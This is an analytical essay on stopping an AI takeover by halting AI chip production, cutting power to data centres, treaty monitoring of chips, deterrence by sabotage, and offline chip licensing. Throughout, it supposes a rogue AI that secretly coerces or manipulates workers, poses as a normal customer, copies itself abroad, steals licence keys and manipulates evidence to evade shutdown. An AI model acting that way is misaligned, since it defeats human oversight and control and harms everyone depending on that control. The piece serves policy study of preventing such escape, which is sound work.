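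Employers also have a reason to build fabs that workers can't stop by walking out. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) reports that Samsung has built a system for sharing production data with its equipment and parts suppliers, as groundwork for fabs with no workers. The headline presents this as a way to end the leverage that strikes give unions. A fab that can run through a strike could also keep running if its engineers walked out because they feared an AI takeover, so Samsung would be removing that safeguard for ordinary business reasons, even if no AI asked for it.

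Data centres may be easier to automate than fabs. Both have fixed aisles and standard equipment, but swapping a failed server is simpler than repairing a lithography machine. Robots that could replace the parts around installed chips would keep those chips running longer, which would help an AI survive a halt in chip production even if the robots could never make a chip.

### People who keep the fabs running

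An AI does not need robots if people will do the physical work. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares AI without bodies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. People would be right to worry about them, because they could influence events on Earth through other people and buy whatever they could not make.

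Some people making chips might not know they were helping an AI. Others might know but want the money, or be afraid to refuse. Cotra thinks an AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret.

The number of people an AI would need therefore matters, as does their skill. Cotra asked Lee about a milestone that might come well before full self-sufficiency, when millions of robots do most of the work and about a thousand unskilled people do the remaining physical jobs, with an AI telling them what to do. Lee thought the AI would need tens of millions of people. He argued that if a thousand were enough, the AI could replace them with unreliable robots that it constantly repaired.

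If Lee is right, an AI will need a very large human workforce until shortly before it needs none, so there would be little time when a small captive group would be enough. But even on his view, the workers may not need much expertise. Today, a strike by chip engineers would be devastating because nobody else knows how to do their jobs. Once an AI can guide untrained people through the work, they could replace the engineers. Specialists could lose their power to stop the fabs many years before the AI stopped needing human workers.

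People might also keep working because they do not believe that a takeover is happening. *Slopworld 2035*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI that is less intelligent than people but still disempowers them, helped by hype, greed and overconfidence. Disbelief would be a problem in an ordinary emergency too, because stopping the fabs would cost chipmakers a fortune and the evidence would probably be open to doubt. Some engineers and officials would reasonably, and perhaps correctly, conclude that it was a false alarm.

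In the *Foom & Doom 1* exchange, one participant asked why an AI could not become a dictator as Stalin did, without superhuman abilities. The sceptic replied that Stalin spent years building alliances and took over a state that already existed. A takeover of this kind would be slow, but it would leave industry intact, and the people running the fabs might see only a change of leadership and carry on as usual.

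The best reply to these arguments is that secrecy would limit what the AI could do. While it had to pass as a normal customer or a helpful adviser, it could not openly seize supplies or punish people who refused to work. If it acted openly, it could no longer rely on people's ignorance, and many of its helpers might turn against it. A few companies or governments could stop most production, so human cooperation would defeat the option only if the AI could keep those few on its side, or uncertain, until it no longer needed them. That would be hard, but much easier than building a chip industry from nothing.

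## The case for closing down AI chip production before any crisis

If governments stopped AI chip production before any AI could influence them, they would only have to deal with one another. Proponents of early closure also want to act while the stock of installed chips is still fairly small. If that stock's computing power grew about 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of chips sold has recently done, waiting three years would leave nearly 16 times as much computing power in data centres when production stopped.

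### Dismantling the supply chain

David Scott Krueger, an AI professor, argues for closing down AI chip production in his April 2026 essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. He founded Evitable, an organization that wants to end the race to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. He wrote the essay after watching a documentary that seemed to offer only two futures, one with pervasive government surveillance and one in which terrorists use AI to make biological weapons. He thinks there is a third choice because AI progress depends on enormous investment in hardware, and governments could get rid of that hardware.

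He would remove both the AI chips already in data centres and the fabs that make new ones. He traces the supply chain back through ASML's machines and Zeiss's optics to mines in North Carolina, and says governments could easily close these factories and mines if they wanted to. His proposal goes further than Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres, because leading hardware companies would have to shut down much of their business.

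The essay leaves open whether TSMC would close completely. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI if AI hardware went back a decade, since phones and laptops have hardly improved in that time. That suggests somebody would still make phones and laptops, but one reader pointed out that closing the mines could stop that too. Governments could instead ban only AI chips and let the fabs make other kinds. This would be much cheaper, but working fabs could go back to making AI chips, so they would need inspectors for as long as the ban lasted.

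To make closure acceptable, governments would buy out the companies. They would also offer to buy chips that officials had lost track of, perhaps at well above the market price. Krueger does not estimate the cost of either. Buying the chips would probably be cheaper before a halt than after it, because chips become more valuable once nobody is making them, and governments would have to outbid the black market.

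He thinks the United States and China must both take part, and that an agreement between them might be enough to bring in everyone else. He expects the United States to be the main obstacle, because it is far ahead in AI and is racing hardest to build superintelligence.

Krueger warns that closure will become less effective the longer governments wait. Chipmaking technology will spread, and there will be more chips to find. Any search will miss some of them, and people will be able to do more with those as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, improve. If the danger grows slowly, he fears that governments will drift into mass surveillance to control it. If it arrives suddenly, in a disaster he compares to Chernobyl, they may try to stop AI by any means, including bombing data centres at the risk of a world war. He cannot show that they would, but the idea of using force to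 stop AI has become more respectable. When Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb one another to prevent superintelligence, most people considered it a fringe view. Two years later, a former chief executive of Google co-wrote a paper arguing that countries might go to war over superintelligence.

### A draft treaty that keeps the factories open

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed plan, but it stops short of closing the fabs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train AI, potentially for decades. The coalition would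 have to know where the chips were to enforce the limit.

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to an approved data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The United States and China could also agree to cap annual production at a level that replaced old chips and allowed modest growth. Treaty members could buy chips fairly freely but would need both governments' approval to buy chipmaking equipment, because a country that left the treaty could keep using the equipment for years. Research into better AI chips, or better ways to make them, would be illegal.

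Scher and colleagues say AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips, partly because AI chips have so much high-bandwidth memory. A fab could therefore keep making phone chips under inspection. If monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips, but inspectors would still have to check that the fabs had closed or were making something else.

For existing chips, members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bring it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters might have to move to a monitored site, where their owners could still use them remotely. Governments could buy chips outright or attract owners with benefits such as subsidized electricity.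 They could also buy broken chips to prevent secret repairs.

The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Companies could keep running larger existing models, but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

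The 16-chip limit follows from these thresholds:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second at full speed × share of full speed achieved).

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its full speed in a fast, low-precision mode, or roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters would be much faster, so the plan is to find them first.

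| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

These targets would let officials find most clusters before anyone could finish a prohibited run on them. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, but they are also the hardest to hide. The treaty's 120-day deadline looks optimistic given the two-year target for the smallest clusters.

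The same figures show that closing the fabs would not be enough to prevent dangerous AI. A single large data centre could train a prohibited model in an afternoon with the chips it already has. Both plans therefore have to deal with existing chips as well as new production.

Once the chips were in approved data centres, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they still could not rule out prohibited training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

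Under the draft treaty, members would normally supply no AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that refused to join, and would restrict its access to other advanced chips. If it tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. Krueger hopes early agreement will avoid violence, but this draft would only make violence less likely. A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, provided it gave up or disabled its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing this would be hard. North Korea left the main nuclear weapons treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

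Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the chips and closing the supply chain. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to build the hardware for superintelligence, which would give others much longer to stop it. But everyone would lose the AI services they already use, and Scher and colleagues are not convinced that the extra time justifies this loss, because they think monitoring can work. If it can't, the case for closing the fabs is much stronger.

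### Chips that inspectors miss

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips under such a deal, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to the rest.

The remaining 1.5% would still leave about 300,000 chips hidden, out of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025. That many H100s in one place could pass the draft treaty's training limit in under an hour, though they would probably be scattered, which would make them far less useful. The 1.5% figure may also be too low, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They also point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, whatever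 their share of the total. This supports acting early, because 1.5% of a much larger stock would mean many more hidden chips.

One clear advantage of a complete halt over monitored production is that nobody running a secret project could divert new chips to replace the ones that failed. If GPUs last five to seven years, as Heninger estimates, a hidden stock would slowly wear out. But better software could more than make up for the losses. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what had once taken nearly 3,900. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient AI, though such research would be harder to police than a fab.

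Proponents disagree about whether to put more effort into restricting chips or software. The AI Futures Project would let computing power keep growing and try to slow progress in software. One participant in an online discussion of the plan preferred the reverse and guessed, without giving a calculation, that heavy limits on the supply of chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years, even if software research continued. A shortage of chips would slow that research too. The project's scenario includes a longer shutdown as an alternative, and one of its authors conceded that this might be better than the main plan.

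Secret factories seem a smaller problem than secret chips, because a competitive fab would be hard to hide. A government that already has fabs could cheat more easily than by building a secret one, by making AI chips in a plant it had declared as making phone chips. China could do this, so closing TSMC alone would achieve less than Krueger's description of the industry implies.

### Watching chips or watching people

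Critics fear that any strict control of AI chips would lead to mass surveillance. Supporters of such controls often compare the chips to uranium, which governments already monitor closely. Critics answer that uranium has few uses, so officials can control it without watching everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have thousands of legitimate uses, and inspectors might have to look at people's work to see which uses were dangerous.

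In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander responds to the more general fear by comparing the AI Futures Project's plan, which he defends, with American rules on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which irritates doctors and patients but has not turned the country into a dictatorship. He expects the plan to make chipmaking one of the most heavily regulated industries, and he accepts that its ban on training new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. The plan might later require a tax on ordinary phones and computers if they became numerous enough to train advanced AI.

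The comparison works fairly well for a treaty that keeps the factories open, but less well for closure, because the United States lets companies make Xanax. If governments removed the chips, they would have fewer users to monitor, but some people would still know how to make more. Krueger accepts that governments might have to watch these people to make sure they did not start again elsewhere, though he says this would be nothing like mass surveillance.

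Whether closing down AI chip production would work depends on how many people governments would have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most important AI hardware companies employ about a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial. They suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals. But if governments closed the companies, officials would have to monitor the engineers individually. Paying the engineers well to do other work would probably help. In 1994, governments set up a centre that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, partly so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb.

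A treaty would also give great power to the governments that controlled the remaining chips. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reply if somebody is about to build it, but if superintelligence is much further away than they fear, the treaty could concentrate power for decades to prevent something that was not going to happen soon.

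### Joining before there is a disaster

Governments would have to give up a lot before they knew how much danger they were in. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end America's technological lead. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these sacrifices, but acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to it.

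Their draft gives countries a reason to join, because members can keep buying and using AI chips and outsiders generally can't. Full closure would remove this incentive, since no one would get new chips. Governments would have to rely on compensation, threats and a shared fear of AI. Compensation might win over chipmakers, but it would be less likely to persuade a government that saw AI as the key to its military power.

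Proponents reply that waiting for clearer evidence is dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce a dangerous AI. Once one exists, governments would have to control every computer that could run it as well as those that could train another. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive inspections. They propose starting with modest steps, such as tracking chips and setting up emergency hotlines, and adding stricter ones as governments become more worried.

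Alexander also wants to prepare early, but he doesn't expect a full agreement until the danger is obvious. Even in the optimistic scenario he is defending, the plan remains politically unthinkable until 2028 or 2029. If the installed stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent rate, it will be many times larger by then, and AI might be much better at influencing people. An agreement at that point would lose much of the advantage of acting early.

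### Early closure and emergency closure

Early closure and a last-resort halt would rely on the same bottlenecks in chip production, and both would leave millions of chips running unless governments dealt with those separately. The biggest difference is how much governments would know when they acted. In an emergency, officials would have strong evidence about a particular AI, whereas governments that closed the industry early would be acting on a general fear of AI systems that did not yet exist. They would therefore need to persuade far more people that closure was worthwhile.

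If countries agreed to close the fabs before a crisis, the closure would be much easier. Companies could finish orders for other customers, hospitals and banks could prepare for a shortage, and legislatures could agree on compensation, which the American constitution requires when the government takes private property for public use. Engineers and toolmakers could help to shut the fabs in an orderly way. In an emergency, some of them would refuse, and governments might not know whether an AI had influenced that decision. However, any country with an essential part of the supply chain could block a plan that relies on consent.

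Early closure would also have more time to work than an emergency halt, which might have only months to weaken an AI that is already trying to take control. It would aim to stop the stock of AI chips from growing and, if governments also restrict existing chips, to prevent anyone from building such an AI. It would also interrupt the automation of fabs, so chipmaking would probably depend on people for longer.

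Krueger's proposal could be harder to reverse than an emergency order because he wants the hardware gone for good. Rebuilding after a long closure would probably take more than the three to five years needed to replace a single fab, since suppliers would have gone out of business and engineers would have retired or forgotten what they knew. Governments could keep some plants idle but intact to make restarting easier, but this would also make it easier for a country to break the agreement.

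A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted might be the best preparation for an emergency, even though it would leave the chip factories running. Governments would already know where most of the chips were and have inspectors in the factories. They would also have agreed on rules for halting production, so they would not have to negotiate them during a suspected takeover.

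## The case for stopping running computers instead of factories

Halting the supply of new chips would leave the installed ones working, so some people think an emergency calls for action against the computers themselves. Cutting the power to a data centre stops every chip in it at once. If the alarm turned out to be false, the owner could restart the machines, probably within days, whereas a destroyed fab would take years to replace.

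Geography also favours this approach, at least for the American government. If an AI were using all the world's AI chips, shutting down the American data centres would remove about 72% of its computing power within a day, based on Epoch AI's estimate of where recent chips have gone.

But the loss would not last if the fabs kept working. The time the remaining computers would need to grow back to the original total is

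time in years = ln(1 ÷ share still running) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

If 28% of computing power kept running and grew 2.5 times a year, it would return to the original level in about 1.4 years. This figure is rough, because the chips that now go to America would need buyers elsewhere, but it suggests that a shutdown should be combined with a supply halt. The shutdown would reduce computing power immediately, and the halt would prevent anyone from replacing it.

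The hard part is knowing which computers to stop. An AI that had copied itself to other countries would survive the loss of the data centres that officials knew about. A register of chips like the one in the November 2025 draft treaty would help, but governments would have to set it up beforehand.

### RAND's search for a worldwide option

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, considers what the United States could do if it had no such preparation. He assumes that an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He also supposes that it might be able to function without human maintainers. If it could, people would already have lost the leverage that Heninger describes, and withholding chips would achieve little.

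Vermeer chose options that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. A supply halt fails the second condition because most essential factories are in other countries. Three options seemed to meet both conditions: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue one.

The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear explosions in space, set off to damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option. Nobody could know in advance how much computing equipment the pulse would disable, because buildings and ordinary protective features would shield some of the equipment. The pulse would also do enormous harm to power grids and other infrastructure. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them and retaliate.

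An internet shutdown might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. But the internet has few central points to switch off, and many of the companies that run its main routes are outside the United States. A capable AI might also find other ways to communicate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to track it down without the internet. The shutdown would also cut connections that banks, emergency services and armed forces depend on.

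Vermeer considers specialized AI more likely to work than the other two, although the idea is highly speculative. One type would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. The restrictions needed to keep these programs under human control might leave them too weak to win. Their main advantage is that their owners could give them entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it could break into. A general shutdown would remove this advantage, so officials would have to decide early which data centres to keep running for their own use.

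Vermeer left out military strikes on computing sites and power supplies because they seemed, on a brief first look, hard to carry out on a global scale. That is a reason to doubt strikes against an AI that has already spread everywhere, but it matters much less if the AI still depends on a few large data centres. He also left out cutting the power to individual data centres, because his paper covers only global measures, but he thinks local options are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. He suggests that if officials could identify the right targets, they might cut the power to a group of data centres or a whole region and avoid the damage of a pulse.

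His test for the pulse applies equally well to the other measures. The attack would have to harm the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it harms people's ability to keep fighting. An AI that could restore itself from backups, or that had well-shielded robots, might recover while people were still repairing their power grid, so a measure that badly hurts the AI can be a mistake even when humanity's survival is at stake.

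Cutting the power to one data centre passes this test easily if most of the AI is inside. It is less clear that shutting down every data centre passes, because people would lose the computers they might need to find the remaining copies. Halting the supply of new chips would barely affect either side on the first day. As existing chips wear out, both sides lose computing power, and the result depends on which of them can manage better with less. An AI that controlled most of the installed chips could keep them for itself and leave people with the shortage.

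Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis should be the priority. He also thinks that planning with other countries beforehand would make more options available, including quick local and national responses. A supply halt could be one of them. His colleagues have also worked on preparation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges AI developers to prepare containment measures that they can adapt and use quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing rogue AI agents.

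### Threatening other countries' data centres

A government can shut down data centres on its own territory by law, but not those in a rival country. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), an article for TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to stop large training runs and shut down the biggest clusters of AI chips. If a country outside the agreement defied it, he argued, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

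One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum took the article as a call for governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, and saw this as a reason to take warnings against naive utilitarianism more seriously. Naive utilitarians justify extreme acts by adding up the expected benefits. Yudkowsky proposed that governments act to enforce an agreement, which is very different from individuals acting on their own authority. But a country that had never signed the agreement would hardly see the bombing of its data centre as law enforcement.

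The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, later wrote in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such a policy works only if outsiders can detect and interrupt AI progress at some level, and if interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human AI. In a suspected takeover, it may already be too late for that. Bombing the data centre that trained an AI would do little good if copies were running in ten others.

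In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that countries would be alarmed enough to sabotage a rival on the verge of building superintelligence. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now leads Meta's work on superintelligence. Countries might begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, keeping physical attacks as a last resort. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the physical targets would include both computing sites and their energy supply. If every country expected this response, none would gain much from racing ahead.

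They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They deny advocating attacks and say that a well-managed threat would help avoid conflict. They also distinguish MAIM from an older idea, in which a small group would use advanced AI to do something like "melting all GPUs" before anyone lost control of superintelligence. That would remove the installed stock at once, but it would require an AI powerful enough to do it and safe enough to trust. MAIM relies on cyberattacks and other means that governments already have.

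In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford doubts that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. He points out that a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line. AI projects become more capable gradually, often in secret. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, or attack a harmless project if it acts on an early suspicion. Officials who suspected an AI takeover would face the same problem, and the AI might also be manipulating the evidence.

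*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could have the welcome effect of slowing all sides down. But it warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Erica Lonergan is more dismissive, presenting MAIM in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) as an example of the hype about how AI will transform deterrence.

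Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that since countries are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, it is better to add measures that make the threats more stable. This is a reasonable answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world without threats, but a less convincing one to Wildeford, because a country determined to act can still misjudge when to do so.

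Even if MAIM works between governments, it is poorly suited to an AI that has already escaped. Deterrence works only if somebody can stop the project to avoid the attack. A government that had lost control of an AI could not promise to do that, and might be one of the AI's victims. Other countries would do better to help that government shut down its data centres. They would have reason to consider a strike only if the government refused or the AI had gained influence over its decisions, and even then a strike could start a war.

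### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 provides evidence of what attacks on data centres do. On 1 March, an attack started a fire at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026) reported disruption to at least 60 core cloud services. Two days later, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

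Besides the damage from the explosions, the strikes started fires, authorities cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, so the standard backup plans failed.

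Most of the lost service has not been restored. In April, Bahrain lost a second zone and its whole region went offline. More than six months after the first strikes, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five in each place, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

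AWS's customers recovered much faster than its buildings. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reports that the ride-hailing company Careem was fully operational again within days. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, and most were able to do so by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*.

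An AI with copies in several countries would be in much the same position as Careem. Losing a few sites would put hardware out of action for months or longer, but its software would keep running elsewhere. This supports Vermeer's doubts about using strikes on a global scale. However, AWS customers could move only because other data centres had room for them. If governments shut those down too, or if an AI needed thousands of closely connected chips, moving would be far harder. The Gulf sites were also general cloud facilities, so they provide no direct evidence of how strikes would affect a large AI system.

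The attacks have not driven the industry away from the region, but owners and governments are adapting. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that construction had generally continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf, despite Iran's renewed threats against Western technology companies. The Emirates is considering spreading its largest planned AI campus across the country, and Hindustan Times reported that officials had also discussed underground data centres and drone defences. If other countries took similar measures, governments would find it harder to stop an AI's computers by force, which would support the claim in *Against racing to AGI* about where that kind of deterrence leads.

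Replacing destroyed hardware also requires new chips, which a halt in chip supply would cut off. The *Hindustan Times* article puts the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity, largely because of the chips.

### Chips that need a licence to keep running

Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue. This idea, known as offline licensing, would let governments stop every licensed chip within weeks by withholding that permission.

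A chipmaker or regulator would keep a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign a licence for each chip. The chip would check the signature, run for a fixed time or until it had done a fixed amount of work, and then stop or slow drastically until it received a new licence. The owner could load the licence by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection. Officials could stop the chips by refusing to sign new licences, even if they didn't know where the chips were. Most other ways of stopping an AI that has spread fail because they require that knowledge. Officials could also easily reverse the decision after a false alarm.

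If each licence lasted a fixed number of weeks and the renewal dates were evenly spread, the share of licensed chips still running would be

share running = 1 − (weeks since the last renewal ÷ length of licence in weeks).

With four-week licences, half the chips would stop within two weeks and the rest within four. Licences that allowed a fixed amount of work would be less predictable, because an AI could leave some chips idle and save their allowance for later.

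The main limitation is that the lock has to be in the chip before the emergency. If every new AI chip had a lock from a certain date, and total installed computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, locked chips would provide about 60% of that power after one year and 84% after two, ignoring older chips that wore out. Chips without locks would keep running. A software update might add locks to some of them sooner, but an AI that controlled a data centre could refuse the update.

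Part of the technology exists. Modern AI chips already check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, and a licence would use the same kind of check. It is harder to stop people removing the lock, because whoever has the chip can examine and tamper with it for as long as they like. An AI with skilled human helpers might remove the lock from a small number of chips, but doing this for a data centre with 100,000 chips would be slow.

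US lawmakers have shown more interest in finding chips than in switching them off. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, mainly to catch smugglers. That would help officials find the chips in an emergency but would not stop the chips from running. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing optional software that would let data centre operators see where their chips were.

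Nvidia opposes anything that would let outsiders disable its products. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. He also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be firm, since China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold there.

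The security objection is especially serious in a takeover. An AI that stole the signing key could keep its own chips running and shut down everyone else's. It could also try to deceive or bribe the people who signed the licences. Dividing the key among several governments would make it harder to steal, but if all of them had to sign every renewal, any one of them could switch off the world's AI chips by refusing. Requiring only a majority would prevent that, but an AI could then keep its chips running if it won over most of the signatories.

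## How quickly a supply halt would weaken an AI

The chips now in data centres do not need a licence to run, so after a supply halt they would keep working until they broke. Researchers can estimate the number of chips from chip companies' reported sales. The chips' lifespan is much less certain, and the most widely repeated estimate comes from an anonymous source.

### How much computing power exists

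By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This measure, the H100-equivalent, compares chips by how many simple arithmetic operations they can do each second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The number of chips sold was also roughly 20 million, because the total includes many chips weaker than an H100 and many stronger ones.

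Not all of this computing power was in use, because owners have to install chips after buying them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay between sale and use is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale before the data centre receives the chip, for instance when it sells to a server maker, so three months is still a reasonable guess for the whole delay.

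The stock must be much larger now. It roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If it grows 2.5-fold to threefold in 2026, companies will have sold 50–60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but recent shipments from one large supplier, Broadcom, fit it. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before.

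The 2.5-fold yearly growth in quarterly sales that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had just begun to ship. Epoch AI estimated earlier that total computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes the 2023 surge, so 2.5 is a better guide to what a halt would interrupt now.

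These estimates are rough. The high end of most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the low end, and the totals include broken and retired chips. Epoch AI thinks including them makes little difference because most of the stock is new. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5) and 84% is less than two years old. An AI that took control of these chips would therefore have hardware with most of its working life left.

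Because of the same growth, a halt would set back an AI that wants to expand. After one year without new chips, it would have 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years at most 16%. The loss could be greater for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, because they depend heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, both of which have improved quickly. Taking these into account, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If that continued, a one-year halt would leave only about 22% of the capacity for agents that would otherwise have existed.

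### Chips already on their way

Computing power would keep growing for a while after the fabs stopped. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that the processor leaves the fab about ten weeks before Nvidia or another designer sells the finished chip, with testing, packaging and assembly in between. If governments stopped only the fabs, chips could keep reaching buyers for about ten more weeks, and the buyers might need three months to install the last of them.

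With production growing steadily, the resulting increase in working computing power is

growth after the halt = 2.5^(weeks from fab to operation ÷ 52).

If a chip takes ten weeks to finish and 13 to install, an AI's computing power could grow by 50% over those 23 weeks before its hardware began to decline. If installation took only four weeks, the increase would be about 28%. Stopping the memory plants on the same day as the chip factories would reduce the increase, because some processors would have no memory to go with them, although Nvidia's stock of memory could supply some of these.

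An AI with money and a plausible front company might also be able to buy finished chips from Nvidia's inventory after every fab had shut down. In January 2026, that inventory had cost $21.4 billion to produce, including $8.8 billion of finished goods and $8.8 billion of partly made ones. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of the inventory to GPUs. A B200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, costs about $6,400 to make, so the finished goods alone might have included about a million GPUs. Reuters reported that roughly 700,000 older H200s were in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers awaiting export approval.

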